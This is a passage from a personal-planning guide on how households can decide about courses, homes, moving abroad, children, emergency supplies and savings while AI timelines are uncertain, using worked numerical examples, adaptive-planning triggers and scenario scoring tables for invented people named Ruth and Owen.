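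Starting can therefore be a better way to learn than waiting. Suppose Ruth can begin the commitment in the example and stop after a year with a total loss of 15. If she gets perfect news during the year, starting is worth 60 − 0.4 × 15 = 54, compared with 50 for waiting. If she gets no news, she continues, and starting is worth 44, compared with 34 for waiting. Starting is also better at every level of accuracy in between. Waiting for perfect news would be better only if she lost more than 25 by stopping.

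### Long projects

People also avoid long commitments because AI might arrive before the payoff. Ord once thought he had no time to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. By his figures, a five-year book project keeps 80% of its value after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first, so an alternative that pays off at once is better only if it is worth more than 80% as much as the book would be without that risk. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best. When the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI. His examples of long projects include a PhD and a major career change.

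The discount depends on the forecast, so someone who sees a 60% chance of AI within five years should count only 40% of the book's value. Ord also notes that work on AI safety may be more valuable now, while few people do it, which favors shorter projects for some of his readers.

Ord's figure needs adjusting for Ruth's choices, because a home is useful from the first night, whereas a book's benefits come at the end. If a commitment's benefits and the 20% risk are both spread evenly over five years, it keeps about 90% of its value. On the other hand, Ord's calculation gives no value to a book that comes too late, but a house Ruth can't pay for could leave her worse off than if she had never bought it. For commitments like that, she has to include the loss, as in the example with the −40.

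### Degrees and jobs

On the earlier figures, Ruth's accountancy course is worth about $211,000 after costs if the extra pay is safe, but loses her about $3,000 if there is a 20% chance each year that the extra pay vanishes. Deferring the course for a year would cost her about $12,000 in the first case, because she would have one year less of higher pay. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, waiting costs her $6,000 on average. Even if the wait told her exactly which case was true, it would save her only $1,500 on average, by letting her skip the course in the second case. So if the course is worth taking at all, she should start now.

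The decision is closer if AI might make accountants unnecessary before she qualifies. Finishing the course would then waste the full $36,000, but she could stop after the first year, having spent $12,000. At even odds, her expected loss would be $6,000, about the same as the cost of deferring, and she would also have a certificate that might be worth something.

A full-time student has more to lose each year, so the terms for stopping matter more. A leave of absence with a guaranteed place is much safer than withdrawing and reapplying. Before pausing a degree to work on something urgent, a student should get written confirmation of how long the university will hold the place and whether any scholarship will continue.

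Westenberg, in *How to Live Without Options*, traces a popular distinction to Jeff Bezos's 2015 letter to Amazon's shareholders. Decisions that can't be reversed are called one-way doors and should be made slowly, while those that can be reversed are called two-way doors. *The Options Cage*, an essay on a finance blog, counts quitting a job as a two-way door, because someone who goes back to an old job may get lower pay and a bruised ego but will survive.

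Ruth may find it hard to return to payroll after leaving. Employers are hiring less than in 2022, and if AI takes over the work, her old job will disappear just when she wants it back. She should estimate how hard a decision would be to reverse in the scenario where she would want to reverse it. An agreed period of unpaid leave gives her a better way back than a friendly manager's promise, but even agreed leave won't help if the whole department closes.

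### Homes and moving abroad

Mowshowitz answers "Maybe" on whether to buy a house. Buying lets people borrow cheaply, but it ties up money and ties the buyer to one place. He suggests asking how hard the purchase would be to undo psychologically.

The financial side is easier to estimate. Suppose a renter can buy a $300,000 house with $30,000 down, owning costs her $500 a month less than renting something similar, and the fees for buying and later selling total $24,000. She breaks even after four years. If her wages stop and she has to sell after two, she is $12,000 behind, and a 10% fall in the price would lose her another $30,000, her whole deposit. Kept as cash, that money would have covered ten months of living costs at Ruth's level. Waiting a year costs $6,000, so she needs a good reason to wait. A thin cash reserve is a better reason than the hope of a clearer AI forecast.

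House prices could fall if office workers lost their jobs together and many owners had to sell at once. But some argue that land will hold its value when AI makes most goods cheap, because nobody can make more of it. Ruth already has a house, and the larger one would stretch her budget if she had no wages, so she can wait to buy it until she has the accountant's salary.

Moving abroad takes so long that waiting can close off the option. A summary of Todd's advice includes gaining citizenship of a country likely to control the wealth from AI. In an online discussion, *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a young doctor in India planned to emigrate soon and hoped to be a citizen elsewhere within seven years. The doctor doubted that India could afford to support people whose work AI had replaced.

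A seven-year citizenship process that starts in January 2027 ends in 2034. That would be too late for both early scenarios, unless the new country also supported residents who weren't yet citizens, but citizenship could help in the gradual one. Starting in 2030 would delay it to 2037. Someone who already means to move therefore has a reason to begin the paperwork, which is cheap, long before selling a home. Ruth has less reason to go, because she would leave her mother behind and can't know which countries will be generous.

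### Children

The effects of delay are hardest to reverse when the decision is about having children. The OECD similarly notes that postponing climate action may avoid wasted spending, but the warming in the meantime may be irreversible.

Levin (2026), in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, advises people not to rush to have children. He expects advances in fertility medicine in the 2030s to make having children about as routine for women in their 40s as it is for women in their 30s today. This forecast depends on the same rapid AI progress that people are unsure about. If AI comes late, the treatments may come late too, and a woman who waited for them will have lost fertile years she can't get back.

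Suppose Ruth would miss out on a second child if she waited five years and the new treatments didn't arrive. Suppose also that this would be ten times as bad for her as having the child sooner than she would like. Waiting is then better only if she is more than 91% sure the treatments will arrive in time. Levin puts the chance of human-level AI before 2037 above 80%, but the treatments would still have to be developed, and Ruth will be 46 or 47 by then.

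Mowshowitz supports having children, even though he thinks human-level AI would very likely kill everyone if people built it reasonably soon. He would rather exist for a while than never exist. Norman (2026), in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, disagrees with Levin and thinks having children is probably good despite the risk, though he wants to think about it more before having any himself. Whether a life that might be short is worth starting is a question of values, so Ruth won't settle it by following AI news for another year. She may have practical reasons to wait, such as building a reserve before she has another person to support. She knows roughly how long the saving will take, so she can set an approximate end date for that delay.

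### What people with short timelines say they do

Others in the same discussion as the doctor described their own choices. These are anecdotes from a self-selected group, and nobody has tracked how the choices turned out.

The doctor was avoiding specialist training that takes more than ten years but still intended to marry and have children. A programmer who had made large sacrifices to retire early was spending more. One contributor was moving from particle physics into AI safety, another had got back together with a partner of about ten years, and a third had asked out their crushes, which "worked out well". A commenter argued that someone whose AI timelines range from 10 to 200 years probably shouldn't do anything particularly weird yet.

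A biosecurity researcher who expects serious changes within two to five years has described carrying on much as before, saving for retirement and booking dance events a year ahead. He reasons that his personal choices matter most if AI turns out to change little. He does wonder whether buying solar panels was a mistake, because he can't easily get that money back to use for something else.

Several of these people saw a short timeline as a reason to commit to a partner sooner, and the doctor saw it as a reason to avoid long training. Option value could justify both choices, because the benefits of a relationship start immediately, while those of long training come years later.

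### Preparations that can't wait for a warning

Some precautions are so cheap that Ruth has little to gain by thinking about them for another year. Norman recommends spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on them. He has in mind disruptions that are severe but survivable, such as a pandemic or a cyberattack on essential services. His checklist has three parts:

- A reusable respirator that fits, with spare filters, for about £20 to £40. Each adult may need a different size.
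- Better security online, including a password manager, two-factor authentication and a rule that nobody in the family sends money after an urgent message without checking through another channel. AI will make impersonation more convincing.
- Enough food, water, medicine and batteries for one or two weeks.

Torres's *Practical Preparedness Checklist* (2026), written for a university course on AI, sets a smaller target of three to seven days and adds cash in small bills in case card payments fail. Levin suggests copying irreplaceable photos and documents to an offline drive.

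If all this costs Ruth $400 and would spare her $6,000 of harm in a serious disruption, it is worth doing when the chance of such a disruption is above about 7%. She would eat most of the food anyway, so the true threshold is lower. Waiting for a clear warning would be a mistake, because everyone else would get the same warning and shops could sell out of respirators within days.

### The case against keeping every door open

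Mihir Desai, a finance professor at Harvard, thinks ambitious people overvalue their options. In a 2017 essay quoted at length in *The Options Cage*, he describes graduates who take a prestigious job because it will let them do anything later, then take another for the same reason. They become "habitual acquirers of safety nets" and never take the risk the nets were for. Each job also changes them, so by the time they have all the options, they may no longer want what those options were meant to make possible. In *Finance meets humanities*, an interview with Laidler (2017), Desai compared commitments in life to a company's debt, which usefully restrains its managers.

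Waiting also eliminates some options. Ugarte and Schulz mention a friend who got serious about tennis before high school, and peers who did so later never caught up. They also describe a study by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert in which photography students chose one of two prints to keep. Students who couldn't change their minds were substantially happier with their print than those who could swap it later, yet most students wanted the chance to swap. Choosing a print is a minor decision, so the study is weak evidence about commitments as large as a mortgage. But it does suggest that Ruth would be happier with a decision if she stopped reconsidering it whenever a new forecast came out.

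Desai is right about people who already have several safety nets, but Ruth hasn't finished building her first. Many people also make the opposite mistake. *Option Value Neglect* reports a field experiment in a centralised college admissions system where students submit a short list of choices. Including a safe choice lower on the list should free them to aim high at the top. Many students aimed too low with their top choices and also left out safe ones. The researchers found that about half of applicants neglected the value of their later options.

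The calculation should include the benefits of depth that are lost by waiting. If a year of hesitation weakens a relationship or leaves Ruth a year behind in a profession, the 10 in the example should be 20 or 30, and at 16 or more even a perfect signal no longer justifies the wait. *The Options Cage* recommends trying things with a limit set in advance. Someone who wants to run a business starts a small one in the evenings, with a fixed budget of hours and money, and stops if it misses a milestone. Along the way she learns to sell and manage, which she would not learn by spending years saving for an unspecified business.

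### Sorting commitments

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) argues that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the loss from deferring it exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting. A household can use the same test.

1. If a commitment could cost her the home in early AI without support, and she couldn't get out in time, she should shrink it or turn it down.
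2. If she can undo it cheaply, she should try it now.
3. If she can't, she should name something she expects to learn before the deadline that would change her mind. If she can't name anything, she should decide now, and the answer may be no.
4. If she can, she should multiply the chance that the news changes her mind by what the change would save her. Waiting is worthwhile only if the result is larger than the cost of the delay.

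| Commitment | Cost of reversing it | Cost of a year's delay | What a year could teach her | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency supplies and better passwords | Almost none | Small, until the day she needs them | Nothing useful | Now |
| Accountancy course | First-year fees and evenings | About $12,000 if the extra pay is safe | More from studying than from waiting | Start, with a point at which to stop |
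| Leaving her job | High if payroll jobs are disappearing | Depends on the new job | Whether she likes the new work, if she tries it part-time | Try it before resigning |
| Larger house | Fees, and possibly the deposit | Some comfort | Whether the higher salary arrives | Wait |
| Moving abroad | Very high once she has sold up | A year later in the queue for citizenship | Little | Decide now; for Ruth, probably no |
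| Second child | Impossible | Possibly the chance itself | Little from AI news | Decide on other grounds, soon |

She needs to set a date for deciding on each commitment she delays. Otherwise, she could keep waiting for better information until she is too old to have the choice.

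## Setting signals and dates for changing the plan

Suppose Ruth has started the accountancy course and put off buying the larger house. Both decisions depend on guesses about AI that could look wrong within a year, so she needs to decide what would make her change her plans and when she will next review them. Dutch water planners have a similar problem over a longer period, because they have to manage dikes, sluices and lakes without knowing how far the sea will rise.

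### How Dutch planners prepare for an uncertain sea

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for this kind of planning and tries it on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. Planners first define success in terms they can check, which for the lake meant no floods for a hundred years and a water shortage at most about once a decade. They then estimate how long each possible action would keep meeting that standard, and call the end of that period the action's sell-by date.

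Existing policy looked likely to last about 30 years, and modest improvements would add about ten. The lake might eventually have to rise by up to 1.5 metres, but not before about 2080. The plan therefore starts with cheap measures, such as using water more efficiently, and adds building rules that would let a later government raise the lake. Newer modelling suggested that existing policy would last about 50 years, not 30. That error mainly changes when the next action is due, though one of that size could ruin a plan built around a single date.

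Planners decide when to change the plan by watching signposts, which are facts they track over time. A trigger is the level a signpost must reach for them to make a change they have already prepared. The change may repair the plan or take advantage of good news. If the assumptions behind the plan have failed, they reassess the whole plan.

Most actions take time to carry out, so planners can't wait for the sell-by date itself. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, work backwards from it:

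Latest date to decide = sell-by date − time the next action needs

The evidence for the method is limited. The lake example relied on expert judgment and many simplifications, and the 2013 paper repeats an older warning that no short-term result can prove a planning method works.

### A version for one household

Ruth can define success as never missing a mortgage payment or her mother's rent, and having $30,000 a year to live on in old age. Her first actions are to keep her job, take the first year of the course and put $300 a month into her buffer. That plan fails if her wages stop before the buffer is large enough. She doesn't know when that might happen, but she can list signs that would suggest it was near and prepare a response to each. The trigger levels in this section are examples.

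| What Ruth watches | Trigger | Action she has prepared | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her employer's use of AI | A payroll clerk leaves and the firm gives the work to software | Cut spending, put $800 a month into the buffer and apply for other jobs | One payday to start saving; months to find a job |
| Payroll hiring in her region | Job advertisements 30% below normal at two reviews in a row | Pause the course after the current year unless it leads to jobs that are still hiring | Up to a year |
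| Income-support law | A law in force would pay at least half her living costs for as long as she had no work | Stop adding to the buffer and save for retirement | One payday |
| Forecasts of AI | A confirmed change of a year or more in the date of the same event | Recalculate the thresholds for her open decisions | An afternoon |
| The calendar | January 2032 arrives and payroll hiring is normal | Invest any cash beyond six months of costs | A week |

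Another person could check each of these triggers. With a vague trigger like "if AI gets really good", Ruth could argue with herself for years about whether it had been met. The 2013 paper describes the same problem in government, where policymakers sometimes keep targets vague and nobody can tell whether an action has worked. The last row covers the case where AI arrives late. Without that row, she might keep extra cash long after the reason for holding it had gone.

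The Dutch building rules also have a household equivalent. While Ruth has a salary, she can open a line of credit that a bank might refuse her later, and leave it unused.

She also needs fixed review dates. The Dutch programme updates its plans every six years, which is far too slow for AI. Reviews in the first week of January, May and September would catch most changes in the labour market, and she can respond to a trigger at work as soon as it happens.

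### Which signals carry information

Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, split a signpost's usefulness into two parts:

Informativeness = relevance × observability

Relevance is how closely the signpost follows what the planner cares about, which for Ruth is her pay. Observability is how well the available data reveal the signpost despite the noise. Because the two multiply, a signpost that is very weak on either is nearly useless. The warning times in the table are rough judgments.

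| Signal | Warning before her wages stop | How often it misleads her about her pay |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | Possibly years | Often, because employers may not use what AI can do |
| Forecasters' medians | Possibly years | Often, because forecasters disagree by decades |
| Hiring in payroll | Months, perhaps two years | Sometimes, because interest rates and chance also affect hiring |
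| Her employer's use of AI | Weeks to a year | Less often, though trials of software can fail |
| Income-support law | None, but it changes how much a job loss would hurt | Often while it is only a bill, seldom once it is in force |

Benchmarks can show fast progress early. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey in which experts forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

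It is much less clear what such results mean for jobs. In its August update, the AI Futures Project shares Ord's doubt about which task length would mean full automation, and adds that perhaps no finite length would. METR (2025) reports that some people expect automated AI research to transform the economy while others doubt this. It ran a pilot survey of 18 forecasters to find out where they disagree.

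Forecasters' medians have the same weakness, since forecasters rely heavily on benchmarks. The medians also differ widely. In the spring survey, the experts' median date for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all desk work was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gives similar AI about a 50% chance of arriving before 2028.

Hiring is more closely tied to Ruth's pay and may fall before layoffs begin, as it has for young workers in jobs exposed to AI. But local figures vary a lot by chance. If her town normally has ten payroll advertisements a quarter, chance alone would produce seven or fewer in about 22% of quarters. The same proportional drop in a region that normally has 100, to 70 or fewer, would happen by chance in well under 1%. Ruth should use the region's figure because chance affects it less, and check it against what local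 employers tell her, since her town's job market is more relevant to her.

Her employer's behaviour is the most relevant signal, but it covers only one firm. A clerk's departure may mean that the firm is short of money, so she should ask who does the work now. Published scores of each occupation's exposure to AI are a poor substitute. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows that the models behind such forecasts differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable.

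### Signals close to home, and whether they come too late

In flood planning, signals close to the cause of flooding often appear earlier and are easier to separate from noise. Planners may notice a problem in rising global sea level before they see it in flood damage, although damage is more likely to convince officials. Sea level is also a highly relevant signal because planners understand how it causes floods.

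The link between AI's abilities and Ruth's wages is much less certain. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues disagreed far more about how a given level of AI would affect employment than about which level would arrive. A new benchmark record may therefore be easy to observe but of little use for predicting her pay.

Suppose she sees a 5% chance that her wages will stop within two years. If rapid progress on benchmarks would occur in 90% of the cases where they stop and 60% of the cases where they don't, seeing it should raise her estimate only to about 7%. If her employer would hand a departing clerk's work to software in 80% of the cases where her wages stop and 5% of the cases where they don't, seeing that should raise her estimate from 5% to about 46%. These figures are invented, but they show why, when she decides what to do with her money, a signal near her income should count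 for more than one that is likely whether or not her wages stop.

By the time her employer stops replacing clerks, though, it may be too late to do much. If she saves $800 a month, six months' warning could give her $4,800, which covers less than two months of living costs. The 2018 paper describes the same problem with flood defences. When a measure takes a long time and being late would be disastrous, planners may have to decide before they have a clear signal.

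Ruth should therefore compare how long each action takes with how much warning she would get. Building three months of cash takes 30 months at $300 a month, so she can't wait for a trigger to start. Redirecting a contribution takes one payday, so she can wait for news from her employer before doing it. The objection is a good reason to begin the slow precautions now, but it doesn't make benchmarks a better predictor of her pay.

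Ruth can still use early signals to decide when to investigate. When Dutch experts saw signs that sea level might rise faster than the plan assumed, the Delta Programme, the national flood and water plan, ordered more research but did not bring construction forward. The 2018 paper suggests calling a trend strong if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, and weak if chance would produce it as much as 25% of the time. A weak signal may justify research or preparation, but building an expensive dike usually requires a stronger one. Ruth could respond to a striking benchmark result by spending a Saturday testing the new software on made-up payroll records.

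### Two ways to follow the forecasts of 2026

Someone who followed AI news closely could have rebuilt her plan several times in 2026. Suppose Ruth can follow one of two rules. She can replan at every announcement, or she can act on a change only if it lasts through two reviews or appears in two independent sources. Assume she hears about the spring survey in early summer.

| Forecast in 2026 | If she replans every time | If she waits for confirmation |
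|---|---|---|
| 2 April: Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for an automated coder move about a year and a half earlier | Prepares for earlier AI | Notes it at the May review |
| Spring survey: the expert median for AI that outperforms professionals is 2050 | Prepares for later AI | Makes no change, because this is a different group's forecast of a different event |
| 16 August: the AI Futures Project's dates move slightly earlier | Prepares for earlier AI | Acts on April's change in September, because it has lasted |
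| 10 November: a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 | Prepares for much earlier AI | Will note it in January 2027 |

If she replans every time, she changes her plan four times and reverses direction twice. If she waits, she changes it once, five months after the April forecast. If each change costs her $500 in fees and lost time, replanning every time costs $2,000 and waiting costs $500.

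That comparison makes the quick rule look slightly worse than it should, because the AI Futures Project's revisions during 2026 all moved earlier. Somebody who followed only that group would have gained time by acting at once. Over a longer period, its dates have moved both later and earlier. *AI 2027*, its scenario from April 2025, had AI taking over coding in early 2027. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for that was late 2029, and by November he and his colleagues expected an even more capable system in 2027. A scenario isn't a median forecast, but a reader who acted on each of these dates would have gone to the trouble of changing her plan and then changing it back.

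Forecasters sometimes change the question as well as their answer. In August, the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its November post focused on a superhuman AI researcher instead of an automated coder. Ruth can still compare forecasts of the same event, because in August Kokotajlo gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His date for that event moved forward by about a year.

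It is harder to tell whether the November change has a second source. Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's report, so an article that repeats METR's findings adds no new evidence. Raso and colleagues warn that signposts which depend on each other give an "illusory sense of confirmation". If two independent sources each raise a false alarm 20% of the time, both will do so 4% of the time. If they rely on the same evidence, that figure could be 20%. Google DeepMind has its own data, but its statements in October and November supported different conclusions, so they aren't clear confirmation.

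Even a confirmed revision matters only if it moves Ruth's risk past the level at which her best choice changes. If the November forecast raises her yearly risk of losing the extra pay from 4.5% to 14%, she should still continue the accountancy course if it adds $15,000 a year, but she has a reason to stop if it adds only $9,000.

The rule about waiting for confirmation applies only to forecasts. If her employer gives her notice, she should act that day.

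### When a change of plan pays for itself

Changing plans costs money and effort, so a plan that looks slightly better may not be worth switching to. Ignoring interest, Ruth should switch only when:

**Yearly gain × years remaining > cost of switching**

The years remaining are the years the gain will last. Suppose she could earn $2,000 a year more, after living costs, by moving to another city for a payroll job. If the move cost $20,000, the gain would have to last more than ten years for her to come out ahead. With a 4.5% yearly chance that AI ends the gain, and 29 years until she retires, it would last about 16 years on average, so the move would more than pay for itself. With a 14% yearly chance, it would last about seven years on average, so she should stay. A forecast of earlier AI can therefore be a reason not to change plans.

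It can also favour a change that protects her against a loss. The yearly gain is then the size of the loss multiplied by the reduction in its yearly chance. If a different job would cut her chance of a $40,000 loss from 14% a year to 4%, the change is worth $4,000 a year.

The calculation also depends on how often she changes plans. If she does so every four months, a gain of $2,000 a year brings in only about $670 before the next change, and few changes cost less than that. Waiting a little may also bring better information, so the expected gain should comfortably exceed any cost she can't recover.

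### Why Ruth should write her triggers down beforehand

People can also fail to react. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned some participants to read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date.

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports in its abstract that earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs, and didn't raise support for a universal basic income, spending on retraining or limits on automation. When the researchers combined the three groups that had read a date, they found more concern about unemployment but no change in views on policy.

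Participants also estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's. The UC Merced press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the dates barely changed those estimates. Only the group given the date 2060 became significantly more worried, perhaps because that date seemed more believable.

Ignoring one short text may have been sensible. Mass job losses had not arrived by late 2026, so people who dismissed the earliest date were right. But someone who dismisses every date will also ignore a warning that turns out to be correct. The researchers questioned people only once, so they couldn't see whether repeated news would change anyone's mind. They also didn't test whether written triggers help.

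The results still give Ruth a reason not to rely on feeling alarmed at the right moment. If she decides now to save $800 a month once software takes over a colleague's work, she can start on the first payday after that happens, however she feels about AI. She should date the table and give a copy to a friend who will ask about it at each review. She can change a trigger at a review, but not in the week it is met.

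## A complete plan worked through with numbers

Ruth has made her decisions one at a time, but she has to pay for all of them from one salary. The arithmetic is easier to follow for someone with fewer obligations, so this plan is for another invented example, Owen. He is 30, rents a flat on his own in an American city and works in office administration. In January 2027 he wants a plan for the five years to the end of 2031, when the early period ends.

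### What Owen has to work with

Full-time office and administrative staff in the United States earned a median of $1,011 a week in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). Owen earns the same, about $52,600 a year. Pay in these jobs rose about as fast as prices over the previous year, while the number of people doing them full time fell by 3%.

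His retirement savings are typical for his age. Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026), which covers the workplace retirement plans the investment firm administers, gives a median balance of $18,732 for savers aged 25 to 34. On average they contribute 6.7% of their salary, and employer contributions bring the total to 11.3%. For Owen, that means $3,500 a year of his own money and $2,400 from his employer, assuming it matches his contributions dollar for dollar up to that amount. The total is below the 12% Vanguard suggests for someone on his salary and the roughly 15% that the typical household needs to save, according to *How Much Should People Save?* from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College.

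Owen also has $3,000 in cash, enough for one month of expenses. About half of Americans aged 30 to 44 have set aside enough for three, according to the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*.

After an assumed $9,800 in taxes and $36,000 in living costs, he has $6,800 a year to divide between saving, training and fun. He pays into his retirement account from taxed income, so his tax on this salary is the same under every plan. The $6,800 could easily shrink. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) found that American households in the second-lowest fifth by income spent an average of $50,054 in 2024, although many of them contain more than one person. If Owen's rent rose by $250 a month, he would have only $3,800 to divide.

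### Four plans for the same salary

Under the **ordinary** plan, Owen keeps paying $3,500 into his retirement account, spends most of the rest on things he enjoys, and takes on long commitments such as a car loan as they come up.

Under **spend now**, he stops saving, gives up his employer's match and spends his $3,000 in cash as well.

To **save hard**, he moves into a shared flat, which cuts his living costs by $4,000 a year. He also takes on 250 hours of extra paid work a year, which brings in $5,000 after tax.

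Under the **mixed** plan, he cuts his retirement contribution to $2,400, the minimum that gets the full match. He builds a buffer, takes short courses in skills that several kinds of employer want, and avoids commitments he couldn't end within a few months.

| Plan | Own money into retirement, per year | Into cash | Training | Fun | Extra hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3,500 | $600 | $0 | $2,700 | 0 |
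| Spend now | $0 | $0 | $0 | $6,800 | 0 |
| Save hard | $3,500 | $12,300 | $0 | $0 | 250 of paid work |
| Mixed | $2,400 | $3,000 | $400 | $1,000 | 60 of training |

The next table shows how long Owen's cash would last if his wages stopped, and how much he would have for old age if they didn't. The figures exclude interest on cash and are based on investments earning 5% a year after inflation. Owen returns to ordinary retirement saving in 2032 under the save-hard and mixed plans, and at 45 under the spend-now plan. Under the save-hard plan, in 2032 he also invests any cash above $18,000.

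| Plan | Months covered if pay stops at the end of 2028 | Months covered if pay stops at the end of 2031 | Retirement money at 65 if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4 | 2 | $636,000 |
| Spend now | 0 | 0 | $298,000 |
| Save hard | 10 | 24 | $837,000 |
| Mixed | 3 | 6 | $610,000 |

The mixed plan leaves Owen $26,000 poorer at 65 than the ordinary one, a gap he could close by saving an extra $33 a month from 2032. In return, he has three times as much cash at the end of 2031.

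In an emergency, he could also use some of his retirement money. Merrill's *Should you take money out of your 401(k) before your retirement?* warns that a loan from the account usually comes due when the borrower loses the job. But Owen has already paid tax on his own contributions, so under the rules described earlier he could withdraw them after a layoff. With five years of contributions included, the ordinary plan would cover about eight months and the mixed plan ten. The mixed plan's advantage is much smaller for him than it would be for Ruth, who can't draw on her account early.

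Saving hard would give Owen $64,500 in cash by the end of 2031. In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, Levin guesses that most of his readers could invest at most a six- or seven-figure sum before human-level AI arrives. Even with his retirement account, Owen would be near the bottom of that range.

### Scoring the plans

Measuring plans in months of cash leaves out free time, travel and old age, so Owen scores each plan from 0 to 100 on how well his life as a whole would go. Zero means losing his home with debts he can't repay, and 100 means a long, secure life with time for the people and things he cares about.

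| Plan | Early with support | Early without support | Gradual | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 30 | 65 | 90 |
| Spend now | 88 | 10 | 45 | 45 |
| Save hard | 72 | 55 | 68 | 78 |
| Mixed | 82 | 42 | 68 | 85 |

These scores are judgments. No study produced them, and another person could reasonably move many of them by five or ten points.

Spend now scores highest if AI comes early with support, because Owen has already travelled and the support covers his living costs. Saving hard in that scenario leaves him with money he hardly needs and 1,250 fewer hours of free time. If AI comes late, saving hard leaves him with the most money but scores below the ordinary plan because of those lost hours. Someone who likes sharing a flat and doesn't mind extra shifts might score saving hard above the ordinary plan in that case.

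The column for early AI without support is the hardest to fill in, but recent layoffs provide a rough check. From 2023 to 2025, 3.3 million American workers lost jobs they had held for at least three years, and 66.1% of them were working again in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026). Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors* reports that only about 49% of those who had lost full-time jobs and found new ones earned as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey. Six months of cash can therefore run out even in an ordinary labor market. The score of 42 is meant to describe a bad few years that Owen gets through.

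Wages might also never recover. Epoch AI argues that they could fall below subsistence level, though it concedes the argument isn't airtight. In that case, even 24 months of cash would only postpone the same problem, and the 55 for saving hard would be too high.

### What each rule picks

In the "early without support" column, the best score is 55 and the mixed plan scores 42, so its regret is 13. The other regrets are calculated the same way, by subtracting each plan's score from the best score in the column.

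| Plan | Regret: early with support | Early without support | Gradual | Late | Largest regret | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 25 | 66.25 | 30 |
| Spend now | 0 | 45 | 23 | 45 | 45 | 47 | 10 |
| Save hard | 16 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 68.25 | 55 |
| Mixed | 6 | 13 | 0 | 5 | 13 | 69.25 | 42 |

Maximin picks save hard, because its worst score is the highest. Minimax regret picks mixed, as does expected value with equal weights.

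Mixed wins by only 3 points on regret and 1 point on the average. With scores this rough, the table gives good reason to reject spend now but little reason to prefer mixed to save hard.

Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the early period has two scenarios and so early AI gets a 50% chance. If Owen gives each of the three periods a one-third chance and splits the early third evenly between its two scenarios, the mixed plan still leads with 71.7, but the ordinary plan moves into second place with 70, just ahead of save hard at 69.8.

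### Where the answer flips

If the mixed plan scores below 39 in the early-without-support scenario, its regret there exceeds 16 and the save-hard plan does better on regret. Below 38, the save-hard plan also has the higher equal-weight average. Owen's estimate of the score could easily be off by that much. He might need seven months of cash and have only six, or his courses might not help him.

Removing a plan can also change the result. If Owen knows he would never choose the spend now plan, he should leave it out. The best score in the early with support scenario then falls from 88 to 82, which lowers the save hard plan's largest regret from 16 to 12. The mixed plan's largest regret stays at 13, so save hard now wins under minimax regret. The mixed plan's win therefore depends on including an option that Owen may not be seriously considering.

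Under expected value, the answer depends on the odds. Spend now beats mixed by 6 points in early with support and loses by 32, 23 and 40 points in the other scenarios. If *p* is the probability of early AI with support, and *d* is the average loss in the other scenarios, spend now is better when

6*p* > *d*(1 − *p*)

That requires *p* to be above 79% if all the remaining probability is on gradual AI, 84% if it is on early AI without support, and 87% if it is on late AI. Owen would need to be very confident about both the date and the government's response.

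The ordinary plan needs much less. It beats the mixed plan by 5 points if AI comes late, but loses by 2 points if AI comes early with support, 12 if it comes early without support, and 3 if it comes gradually. It comes out ahead when the probability of late AI is above 29% if the remaining probability is all on early AI with support, 71% if it is all on early AI without support, and 38% if it is all on gradual AI.

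Saving hard and mixed score the same in the gradual scenario, so only the other three matter. Saving hard has the higher expected value when

13 × (chance of early without support) > 10 × (chance of early with support) + 7 × (chance of late)

The next table gives expected scores for four sets of odds. The first is close to the surveyed economists' view and the second to Ord's. The last two could suit someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast and expects employers to move quickly.

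| Odds: early with support / early without / gradual / late | Ordinary | Spend now | Save hard | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 3 / 25 / 70 | **81.8** | 44.8 | 74.7 | 79.4 |
| 10 / 10 / 40 / 40 | 73.0 | 45.8 | 71.1 | **73.6** |
| 40 / 20 / 25 / 15 | 67.8 | 55.2 | 68.5 | **71.0** |
| 20 / 40 / 25 / 15 | 57.8 | 39.6 | **65.1** | 63.0 |

The last two rows both assume a 60% chance of early AI, but they lead to different plans because their assumptions about income support differ. Households in Maresca's savings model are uncertain only about when AI will arrive. Someone in Owen's position who expects early AI should spend at least as much time thinking about income support as about arrival dates.

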